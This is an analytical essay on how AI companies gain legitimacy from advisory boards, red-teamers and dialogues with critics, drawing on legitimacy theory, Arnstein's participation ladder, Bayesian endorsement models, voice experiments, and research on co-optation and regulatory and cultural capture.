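# How AI developers use relationships with their critics as a source of legitimacy

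## What are these relationships, and how is influence told apart from legitimacy?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often bring critics and potential critics into working relationships. Four arrangements are common. A company may appoint outsiders to an advisory board that comments on its policies or products. It may invite outside testers, known as red-teamers, to try to make a model fail or misbehave, often before release. Executives and critics meet at international summits on AI. Some companies also hold dialogues with religious leaders or with sceptics of the technology. The critics hope to change what the company does, while the company hopes to learn something useful and to appear responsive to criticism.

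These arrangements are hard to judge from outside because they can give critics influence and developers legitimacy at the same time. For example, a board can stop a bad product and also supply respected names for a press release.

A critic is a person or body with standing independent of the company who has publicly objected to its conduct or could credibly do so. A professor who has never criticized an AI developer counts if little stops them from doing so. Legitimacy is the belief among an audience, such as customers, legislators or journalists, that a company's conduct is proper and that it is entitled to carry on. A survey could in principle measure this belief. Influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the critic. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the alternative never happened. A critic who talks a company into a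 worse decision also has influence.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy*, by the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some society. Most later researchers have worked from this definition. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review Suchman co-wrote, dropped "desirable" because the word blurs legitimacy with reputation and status. The change matters for AI companies because a developer needs its critics, and the people watching them, to treat it as an organisation that may properly go on building these systems, whether or not the critics like it.

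Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A law firm that saves money by having a chatbot review contracts has a reason to accept the chatbot's developer, whatever it thinks of the developer's safety record. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the conduct is right, whether or not the person judging benefits from it. If a developer held back a model because outside testers had found it dangerous, people who would never have used the model might still approve. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being taken for granted. A school that installs an AI assistant on every computer, much as it would install a word processor, has not considered whether the developer's conduct is proper.

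A company cannot pursue pragmatic, cognitive and moral legitimacy by the same means. According to Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, it can build pragmatic legitimacy by handing out benefits, giving outsiders a part in its decisions, or managing appearances. Cognitive legitimacy is mostly beyond a company's deliberate control, and it may collapse if people discover an attempt to manipulate them. Moral legitimacy, on their reading of Suchman, comes only from open public discussion, where the company has to convince its opponents with reasons. Critics matter most for moral legitimacy, because a company needs opponents to win a public argument. Palazzo and Scherer also describe an easier route, in which a company associates itself symbolically with respected people in the hope of gaining some of that respect. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this from open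 discussion, because both bring a company and its critic together.

Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four states: accepted (nobody is questioning the organisation's legitimacy), proper (somebody questioned it recently and was satisfied), debated and illegitimate. Debated organisations have less freedom to act and are watched more closely, and some customers and partners avoid them. An AI developer with prominent critics is debated almost by definition, so it has good practical reasons to want to leave that state.

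### Arnstein's ladder

A critic's seat can look good without carrying any power. The best-known way to judge that power comes from town planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) examined American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, especially Model Cities, which funded cities to plan the renewal of run-down districts. It ranked eight ways of involving residents by how much control they gave residents over the result.

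Arnstein did not count the bottom two rungs of her ladder, manipulation and therapy, as participation. In manipulation, officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support, and in therapy, they try to correct people's attitudes. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. She called these tokenism because residents may hear, speak and even advise, while officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, where residents negotiate as equals; delegated power, where they hold most of the seats; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

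Several researchers have since placed AI practice on the ladder, generally low down. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts users at informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds many supposedly participatory projects stuck in the tokenistic middle, offering user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that give nobody an enforceable right. In *Going Public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed people in commercial AI labs about how they involve the public. Interviewees mentioned consultation most often, usually with outside experts and about the design or usability of a product. Most could say little about what their own organisation did.

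Placing a practice on Arnstein's ladder involves judgement. Groves and colleagues put surveys among the forms of non-participation, whereas Arnstein treated them as a tool of consultation, a higher rung. Arnstein put advisory boards at the very bottom when they "functioned mostly as letterheads", but at placation when members really could advise and others decided.

The ladder also measures formal power, which is not quite the same as influence. In one of Arnstein's own cases, planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, but it changed the plan. And a body with a majority of seats has no influence in a year when it only approves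 what officials would have done anyway.

### The charge of ethics washing

The usual accusation against low-rung arrangements in the AI industry is ethics washing, which means using visible ethical activity to improve a reputation or avert regulation instead of changing conduct. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Van Maanen's *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022) describes a related practice, in which a company shops among ethical principles for those that restrict it least.

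The charge makes two claims, and the second is harder to prove. The first is that conduct stayed the same, which an outsider with enough access can check. The second is that the company meant the visible activity as a substitute for change, which is a claim about motive. Arnstein noted that officials might hire poor residents to co-opt them (to weaken their opposition by bringing them inside), to placate them or to use their skills, and that the hiring could look the same in each case. She reports that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant black leaders to muzzle them, but outsiders rarely get such good evidence of motive.

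Motives inside a company are often mixed. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed called public engagement an obligation, another called it good business, and a third worried about a "marketing veneer of responsible AI". Staff who wanted to work on bias and fairness often had to justify that work as a return on revenue before colleagues would listen. So even a leaked memo that justified an ethics board on commercial grounds would not prove that the motive was purely commercial. Its writer may have cared about the ethics but used the argument colleagues were most likely to accept.

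Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, offer a way round the problem by asking whether a company's ethics office has power within the organisation. They argue that an office with power is not merely symbolic. This seems right, and it replaces a question about intentions with one about what the office can do, which people can at least investigate. But people may still listen to an office that lacks power, as Denver illustrates, so a lack of power does not show that an office is merely symbolic.

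*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) names the opposite mistake, ethics bashing, which treats ethical work as worthless because companies have misused it. The equivalent mistake about critics would be to assume that anyone who accepts a seat on a company's board has sold out.

### Influence and legitimacy can come apart

It is safer to set motive aside and ask two factual questions, whether the critic changed a decision and whether the company's standing improved. The four possible combinations of answers are illustrated below with invented examples.

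| | Legitimacy rises | Legitimacy does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Critic has influence | A company delays a release on its board's advice and explains why. Onlookers think better of it. | A company drops a feature after a private objection. Nobody outside hears of it. |
| Critic has no influence | A company announces a board of well-known critics. The press approves, and every product ships as planned. | A company holds a consultation and changes nothing. Onlookers dismiss it as publicity. |

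Earning legitimacy through real concessions is not an abuse. In the top-left case, people believe the company's conduct is proper because it has improved, and companies would have less reason to make concessions if they could expect no credit for them. Deephouse and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive management of legitimacy, which changes what an organisation does, from symbolic management, which changes how its actions appear.

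The complaint applies to the bottom-left case, but even there the company may have listened to the critic and rejected the advice for good reasons. The harm comes when onlookers take the critic's presence as a sign that the critic agreed or that the company made concessions.

The symbolic route can also fail. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990), in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, warned that organisations that visibly chase legitimacy risk "protesting too much" and being seen as manipulative. A company can end up in the bottom-right case while aiming for the one to its left.

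### Five questions about any arrangement

The terms on which a critic takes part are good clues to which case applies. Five questions cover most of what matters about those terms.

1. Who chose the critic and the agenda? Arnstein describes boards where officials had seated a few hand-picked "worthy" poor who answered to no constituency. An agenda can narrow things just as effectively. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else was on offer. A company that asks its advisers how to word a policy, and never whether to launch the product, gets a similarly tidy result.

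2. Did the advice come before the decision? People who learn of a plan at a late stage have little chance to alter it. They can still lend their names to it.

3. What could the critic see? Members of one kind of neighbourhood council that Arnstein describes signed a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre without learning that it would only refer residents back to the same old agencies. For an AI tester, the equivalent is whether the company provides the model that it will actually release, and for how long.

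4. May the critic publish? A publication right is an agreed freedom to publish findings without the company's approval. Where critics lack one, the public may have only the company's account of what they thought.

5. What must the company do if it disagrees? It may owe the critic nothing, or a written reply with reasons, or a halt until the two sides settle. *The urban right to AI* favours the stronger end, with audit rights and triggers that pause a project, on the ground that participation without enforceable authority is open to capture (the bending of a process towards the interests of those it should restrain).

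Good answers make influence more likely and easier to see, but they do not prove that it occurred. A critic working under poor terms may still persuade the developer.

### What counts as evidence of influence

A convincing claim of influence needs four things: dated advice, a later change in what the company did, a stated reason connecting the two, and evidence that rules out other explanations.

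The date matters because a company can present a decision it had already taken as a response to its critics. The change has to be in conduct. After an unflattering staff study in 1968, the federal department in charge of Model Cities issued a bulletin that repeatedly urged cities to share power with residents, but, as Arnstein notes, it left the requirements for the next round of cities as they were. Somebody looking only at the language would have recorded a success. (Scholars of organisations call a lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling.)

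The reasons that companies and critics give for a company's decisions should be treated with caution, because a company gains by crediting its critics, and critics who have spent a year on an advisory board want to think they achieved something. A reason that someone wrote down at the time, for colleagues rather than the public, is much better evidence than either side's later recollection.

Most claims of influence are weakest at ruling out rival explanations. An AI company might change course because of a new law, a lawsuit, a competitor's move, unhappy staff or a technical delay, or because it had planned to all along. In AI ethics, for example, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Josh Cowls drew up a framework of principles from six existing sets of guidelines, and wrote that it had influenced the AI recommendations of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly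 rich countries. Van Maanen objects that they did not explain what the influence was or how it came about. One could add that a framework drawn from earlier guidelines will resemble other documents that draw on the same guidelines, whether or not anyone at the OECD relied on it.

Philadelphia's Model Cities application comes close to meeting the full standard. By Arnstein's account, the city wrote more than 400 pages and then called a hasty meeting to ask community leaders for their endorsement. They refused, and one threatened a neighbourhood protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to review the text. At the next meeting, the residents handed over a replacement for the section on citizen participation, which turned a weak advisory role into shared power. The city put it into the application word for word, and the residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the proposed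 policy committee. The timing and the exact match rule out coincidence, as well as the possibility that the city had already meant to write the same thing. Arnstein doesn't give the city's own explanation, and she was firmly on the residents' side, although the application itself would show whether she had the wording right.

Philadelphia raises a further difficulty, because the residents got their way by threatening a protest before they had any seats. Arnstein found that only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities had reached a significant degree of power-sharing, and all but one of those had done so after angry demands by citizens. When an AI company gives way to a critic who sits on its board and also campaigns against it in the newspapers, the critic has had influence, but the board may have contributed nothing.

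The standard is demanding, and it will miss some real influence. If a board privately persuades a company to abandon a product, the advice, the date and the reason are recorded only in files that outsiders cannot read, and outsiders are unlikely to notice that a product was dropped. The board's members may also have promised not to talk about it. Sometimes no record exists, because a manager who expects the board to object may drop a plan before showing it to anyone. The critics have then changed the company's conduct without giving any advice, perhaps without knowing that the plan existed. A board that never objects might be one whose objections the company has learned to anticipate, or one whose members it picked for their agreeableness, and the public record would look much the same.

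A lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to conclude that critics had no influence, but a company still needs evidence to claim that they had some. The company usually holds the minutes and earlier drafts, and unless it has promised its advisers secrecy, it can release these records or let the advisers describe what they said.

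## Why is a critic's presence worth more than a supporter's?

Most people who form a view of an AI developer never read its minutes or early drafts. They judge it partly by who endorses it or is willing to appear beside it. A known critic's endorsement should move them more than a supporter's. How much more depends on what the critic has done, and we can work it out with simple probability.

### The unexpected endorser

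The reasoning comes from the study of political advice. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled mathematically how a politician should use advice that may be wrong. Contrary to the usual assumption, he argues that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one if the politician knows which way the bias runs. When an adviser who likes almost every weapons programme recommends another, the politician learns very little. If the same adviser says not to build it, something is probably wrong with it. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that this unexpected recommendation gives a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

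Calvert's main result was that a rational politician may do best to seek like-minded advice. A politician who already favours a project will dismiss an objection from a habitual opponent but take one from a fellow enthusiast seriously. The same reasoning applies to a company's critic. A sceptical public shares the critic's inclination against the company, so it can treat the critic as a like-minded adviser, and the critic's approval carries weight because neither of them expected it.

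### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a company's conduct is sound or unsound, a starting belief of 0.5. A supporter of the company endorses it with probability 0.95 if its conduct is sound and 0.85 if it is not. A critic is harder to please, and endorses with probability 0.5 if the conduct is sound and 0.1 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the belief that the conduct is sound after the critic endorses it:

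(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83

The same calculation for the supporter gives 0.53, so the audience has learned almost nothing from the supporter's endorsement. The critic is five times as likely to endorse sound conduct as unsound conduct, while the supporter is nearly as likely to endorse one as the other. The next part explains the three further cases in the table.

| What the audience sees | Chance if conduct is sound | Chance if unsound | Belief afterwards |
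|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter endorses | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Critic endorses | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Critic attends a meeting | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Critic who is free to speak stays silent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Critic under a confidentiality agreement stays silent | the same either way | the same either way | 0.50 |

A critic's endorsement is informative, even if critics are no wiser or more honest than supporters, because the critic would probably have withheld it from a company that was behaving badly. For the same reason, a supporter's refusal is more informative than a critic's. In the example, belief falls to 0.25 if the supporter declines to endorse, but only to 0.36 if the critic does.

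A critic can also be too hostile to be useful. Someone who would condemn the company whatever it did gives the audience no information by condemning it. *A Model of Expertise* (1999), a mathematical study of a decision maker with two biased experts, reaches a similar result for advice. It finds that consulting two experts who lean in opposite directions is always worthwhile, unless both are extremists.

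### Attendance and silence

Critics may accept invitations for many reasons, such as to object face to face or to see a model before its release. Both of these reasons apply to a badly run company at least as much as to a good one. In the example, the critic attends with probability 0.7 if the conduct is sound and 0.6 if it is unsound, so attendance raises the probability that the conduct is sound only to 0.54. If critics were more eager to confront companies they thought dangerous, attendance would be evidence of unsound conduct.

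An audience that mistakes attendance for endorsement will raise its estimate to 0.83 when it should have stopped at 0.54. The mistake is convenient for the company because attendance is also easier to obtain. On these numbers, the critic attends 65% of the time and endorses 30% of the time. The company can encourage the mistake without lying, by publishing an accurate list of the people it consulted and leaving readers to assume that those people were content.

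A critic's silence can be evidence that a developer's conduct is sound. Suppose a critic who is free to speak complains with probability 0.6 if the conduct is unsound and 0.1 if it is sound. The probability of silence is then 0.4 if the conduct is unsound and 0.9 if it is sound, so hearing nothing raises belief that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.69. If the critic has also attended a meeting, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, belief reaches 0.72. This assumes that the critic has seen enough to notice problems. A critic who gets an hour with a product and a set of slides may stay silent out of ignorance.

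The same critic might be under a confidentiality agreement, as an outsider who tests a company's model may be. If the agreement makes a complaint equally unlikely whether or not the conduct is sound, silence isn't evidence either way, and belief that the conduct is sound stays at 0.5. An audience that doesn't know about the agreement will still raise its belief to 0.69.

Uncertainty about the terms also hurts honest companies. Suppose the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the critic has signed an agreement and will never complain. Silence then raises the audience's belief only to 0.58, even if the critic is free to speak. A company that expects to be judged well so has a selfish reason to grant a publication right and publish its exact terms.

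### Which critics would a company choose?

Calvert's model has no public. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) adds one, a parliament that has to approve the politician's project. The politician wants an adviser both to find out whether the project is any good and to persuade a sceptical parliament. An adviser who shares the politician's leanings is best for judging the project, but one whose leanings are closer to parliament's helps to persuade it.

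Their set-up fits a company considering a product launch, if public approval replaces parliament's vote. In this version, again with invented numbers, the product's merit is equally likely to be any value between −10 and 10, and only the adviser knows it. Everyone adds a personal leaning to the merit and favours a launch if the total is above zero. The company's leaning is +4, because it stands to profit, and the public's is −5. The adviser can say only yes or no.

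A critic with a leaning of −6 says yes only if the merit is above 6. The public can therefore infer from a yes that the merit is between 6 and 10, or 8 on average, which is more than enough to overcome its own leaning of −5. A supporter with a leaning of +6 says yes whenever the merit is above −6, so the average merit after that yes is only 2, and the public remains opposed.

| Adviser (leaning) | How often the adviser says yes | Average merit after a yes | Does a yes persuade the public? | Does a no change the company's mind? |
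|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter (+6) | 80% | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mild critic (−1) | 45% | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Harsh critic (−6) | 20% | 8 | Yes | No |

The same reasoning gives the last column. When the harsh critic says no, the merit could be anything from −10 to 6, with an average of −2. The company's leaning of +4 outweighs that, so it would launch anyway if it did not need the public's consent. The company therefore has the least reason to heed objections from the critic whose approval most persuades the public. Such a critic can supply a good deal of legitimacy while having no influence.

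Of these three, the company does best with the mild critic, who persuades the public and approves more than twice as often as the harsh one. More generally, it would like an adviser just sceptical enough to be convincing. Letterie and Swank point out that parliament can exploit this by pretending to be more opposed than it is, which pushes the politician towards an adviser whose approval is more informative. In the same way, a public that is hard to impress might push the company to appoint tougher critics.

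The choice between a critic and a supporter also depends on how much each knows. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who may tolerate a more biased adviser if that adviser is better informed, and may even drop a friendlier one to keep the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. An AI company might similarly tolerate sharper criticism from someone who understands its models than from someone who doesn't.

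Letterie and Swank let the politician be unsure how opposed parliament is, but they assume that everyone knows the adviser's leaning. This assumption is where their model is furthest from the AI industry, because few people know how hostile a given professor was to a company before joining its board. If a company presents a mild critic as a harsh one, the public will overestimate what the critic's approval is worth.

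### How the signal wears out

A paid critic's endorsement can still be informative. In Letterie and Swank's model, payment makes no difference as long as it does not depend on how things turn out. A flat fee that the company owes whatever the critic concludes would meet that condition. A contract that the company renews each year at its own discretion might not, since the critic may expect an unwelcome opinion to end it. If the hope of renewal raises the chance of endorsement to 0.9 for sound conduct and 0.7 for unsound conduct, an endorsement increases an observer's belief that the conduct is sound from 0.5 to only 0.56. The critic's endorsement is then almost as uninformative as the supporter's in the first example.

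Routine approval has a similar effect even when the critic isn't paid, because the audience starts to wonder whether the critic has become a supporter. For example, an audience might be 90% sure that an academic endorses as sparingly as the critic above, and see a 10% chance that the academic endorses as freely as the supporter. The academic endorses a series of company decisions, each of which the audience initially gives a 50% chance of being sound. The first endorsement raises that chance to 76%. But the supporter endorses 90% of the time and the critic only 30%, so each endorsement triples the odds that the academic is a supporter. After two endorsements, the audience thinks the academic is equally likely to be a critic or a supporter, and a third endorsement raises its belief in the third decision only to 60%.

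When a critic endorses a company again and again, the audience can't tell from the endorsements alone whether the company has reformed or the critic is no longer willing to object. An occasional public objection shows that the critic can still say no, which makes the next approval more credible. A company that punishes every objection weakens the credibility that made the critic useful to it.

### Experiments on being heard

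These calculations concern what an audience should believe, while psychologists have tested how people react when somebody gets a hearing, or "voice" as they call it. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), some participants gave their opinion before an authority made a decision, others gave it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, reports that those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could not change the decision, but they still thought the procedure was fairer than those with no say did.

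The study's participants were judging their own treatment, so they resemble critics more than they resemble the watching public. The study suggests that a company could consult critics after it had already decided and still leave them feeling fairly treated. These critics may then speak more kindly of the company however it behaves, which would make their approval less informative.

The participants in Terwel's own experiments, later published as an article (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2010), were much closer to an audience that only watches. They were Leiden University students who read about a board advising the Dutch government on carbon capture and storage, a technology for burying carbon dioxide underground. The students read which groups the board had heard, then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the board and accepted its advice.

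| Participants | Who got a hearing | Trust in the board | Acceptance of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | Environmental groups and industry | 4.71 | 5.62 |
| | Neither | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 80 students | Environmental groups and industry | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| | Environmental groups only | 3.72 | 4.59 |
| | Industry only | 3.52 | 4.54 |
| 83 students, those informed about the technology | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.26 | 5.67 |
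| | Both groups, but not the public | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| 83 students, those not informed | Both groups and a sample of the public | 5.10 | 5.25 |
| | Both groups, but not the public | 4.98 | 5.20 |

In the experiments with 40 and 80 students, participants never learned what the groups had said or whether the board had taken any notice. They still trusted the board more when it had heard both sides, and in the smaller experiment acceptance rose whether the board decided for or against the technology. This is fairly direct evidence that consultation earns trust from onlookers before they know whether it made a difference. It doesn't show that they trusted the board too much, because nobody can say how much a hearing should raise trust on a seven-point scale.

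The experiment with 80 students counts somewhat against the idea that critics are especially valuable. A board that heard only environmental groups earned no more trust than one that heard only industry (the gap between 3.72 and 3.52 could easily be chance). Yet earlier work in the same thesis had found that the Dutch public tended to trust environmental groups more than industry. The students seem to have rewarded even-handedness. However, the board was a public body with no product to sell. When an AI company consults its critics, the company itself represents industry, so onlookers may feel that both sides are being heard.

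In the experiment with 83 students, half read a text about the technology and half read one about the Dutch climate. Those who read about the technology trusted the board more when it also consulted the public, while the others trusted it about equally either way. If this carries over to AI, consulting critics would improve a company's standing more among people who follow the subject, such as journalists and legislative staff, than among the general public. Terwel argues that students are a demanding test because they tend to be critical of authority. That may be right, but people may not extend the same trust to a company with money at stake.

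### When a hearing looks fake

Researchers surveyed 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation to study what happens when people suspect that a hearing is just for show, which the researchers called "pseudo-voice". The employees rated how much say their managers offered them, how much those managers disregarded their input, how often they themselves spoke up, and how much conflict their team had. Employees who were offered more say generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who perceived more disregard. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict.

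The researchers concluded that offering employees a say can backfire. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, that the benefits of being asked fade when managers ignore the answers. The data do not establish that employees who were asked and ignored were worse off than those who were never asked. The survey also measured everything at one time, so conflict may have been a cause of employees' silence as well as a result of it.

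Fourteen managers answered the same questions and rated their own disregard at 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the employees rated it at 2.08. The gap and the group of managers are both small, but the result suggests that even insiders can miss some pretence. The researchers expected fake consultation to work for a single decision but fail when repeated, because employees would notice that their suggestions had no effect.

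People who watch an AI company consult its critics see much less of the process than those employees did. They did not make the suggestions and usually don't know what they were. Any backlash will probably come only after a critic, a leaker or a journalist tells them that the company ignored the advice. A confidentiality agreement can therefore protect a sham consultation by hiding both the critic's objections and the fact that the company disregarded them.

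### Trust in AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct testing by government. It also cites research in several industries that found audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting did. But unlike an auditor, who gives a verdict on a stated question, a critic who comes to a meeting may not give a verdict at all.

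*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment on trust. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 imaginary AI companies, of which the last 27 counted. Five short statements described each company, covering matters such as its data and the standards it followed. Companies that fully explained how their technology worked scored 1.82 points higher than those that gave no explanation. Companies that envisioned benefits for society and used customers' feedback to guide development scored 1.52 points higher than those that did neither. Envisioning the benefits without using the feedback added only 0.69 points, so the feedback itself added about 0.8. That was more than companies gained from following international standards instead of their own (0.62) or from having technology that coped with a wide variety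 of complex settings (0.14).

The feedback came from customers, who may have no quarrel with the company. More importantly, participants were told that the company had used the feedback, so they were rewarding influence they had no reason to doubt. A real audience usually sees that a company consulted people but has to guess whether it acted on what they said.

A critic's good reputation also may not improve the company's. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes to AI, argues that researchers should not treat trust in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts as interchangeable. Someone may completely trust a computer scientist on a company's board and think no better of the company. A useful experiment would describe the same AI company to three groups of people, telling one that a known critic had endorsed it, another that the critic had only met its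 executives, and the third that the critic had met them under a confidentiality agreement. If trust in the company rose equally in all three groups, people would be making the mistake in the worked example.

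## What does research on regulators and other industries show?

Government agencies brought potential opponents into their decision-making long before AI companies did. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The TVA was a new federal agency with powerful opponents, including private electricity companies. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, and Selznick argued that this promise helped the agency survive. He used the term "co-optation" for absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability.

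In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the appearance of power, or the work that comes with it. It openly sets up committees and associations because it needs people to accept its authority or carry out its programmes. Farmers' associations helped run the TVA's fertiliser trials, for example, but their members did not set farm policy. In informal co-optation, an organisation shares actual power with a group that could do it serious harm. It usually does this quietly, because admitting that one group has special influence would undermine its claim to serve everyone.

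The TVA's informal partners were the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services for farmers. These were close allies of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby controlled mainly by prosperous farmers. The TVA left its farm programme largely to the colleges and gained their political support. By Selznick's account, the colleges and their allies won a good deal in return. The programme favoured better-off farmers over tenants and bypassed the black agricultural colleges. The TVA sided with its partners against other federal farm agencies that wanted to work in the valley. It also gave up a policy the farm interests disliked, which was to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

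So the people with the most influence over the TVA did not need its visible committees, whose members had little. Anyone who studied only the TVA's public arrangements would have missed where it made its decisions. The farm interests had as much influence as any critic of an AI company could hope for, and their influence harmed poorer farmers.

Co-optation may not explain all of that influence. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, so the colleges had an ally on the board from the start. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, explains the agency's early development by the conflicts of the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that view, the colleges seem to have gained influence more because their side won a political conflict than because the agency needed their support to survive.

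### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

Economists have asked a similar question about agencies whose job is to restrain an industry. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for companies that they cannot easily do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. The article is the classic statement of regulatory capture, although it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

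His statistical evidence came from the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. States set looser limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to them. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between 48 states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

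Stigler later wrote that researchers should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too casual. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anybody who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. Some of Stigler's evidence holds up despite this objection. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It is hard to think of a reason for that rule other than protecting railroads.

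Carpenter and Moss speak of capture only where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, a researcher has to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

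They accept that by insisting on intent they will miss some real capture, but they believe that unfounded accusations are far more common.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The commission, he wrote, "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Olney was making a prediction, and, as Carpenter and Moss say, the letter is not direct evidence of what the commission did, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture. An AI executive's email describing an advisory board as good publicity would likewise not be direct evidence of what the board did.

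Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some, and they suspect it is fairly common. The distinction is useful for thinking about critics too. A board whose members have become lenient may still stop an occasional mistake, so evidence that a company has made its critics more lenient is not enough to condemn the board. But a board also reassures people. If legislators watch the company less closely because they believe somebody else is doing so, a lenient board can be worse than none.

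### Cultural capture

Stigler's theory relies on material interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, even though many of the regulators seem to have believed they were serving the public. In 2003, for example, the regulator of national banks proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters and kept the core of the plan, although the vast majority of the letters that were not form letters opposed it.

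Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which an industry gets its way through unstated shared assumptions. He describes three routes, each supported by experiments or field studies. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Route | How it works | A study Kwak cites | How it might reach a critic of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | People trust those they see as members of their own group. | Trainee officers in the Swiss army, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more. | A safety researcher who trained alongside the company's staff thinks of them as colleagues. |
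| Status | People defer to those of high standing, even where the standing is irrelevant. | Players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, received better offers in a bargaining game. | A philosopher defers to a famous engineer on a question of ethics. |
| Relationships | People care what those they meet regularly think of them. | Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on that of the colleagues right behind them, but not if their shifts hardly overlapped. | An adviser who will see the same executives next month softens an objection. |

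These studies make it likely that the same pressures reach regulators, but they don't measure how much the pressures changed banking policy. Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because the banks also had plausible arguments. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully conceded this and added that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them.

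One of his cases involves bloggers who held no public office. In November 2009, the US Treasury invited a group of them to meet senior officials. One of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had felt flattered and grateful, and had left with more sympathy for the officials. He concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, who went to a similar briefing the next year, the Treasury did not pay anyone's expenses, and the only material benefit was cookies. The effect on Waldman can't have been very strong, since he told his readers about it, but a less candid critic might have felt the same way without disclosing it.

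### How far do critics resemble regulators?

Identity, status and relationships can influence anyone, so this part of the theory applies to critics almost unchanged. Like regulators, critics can also be swayed by the prospect of a future job. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and an academic who criticizes AI developers may hope for a job, a grant or computing time from one.

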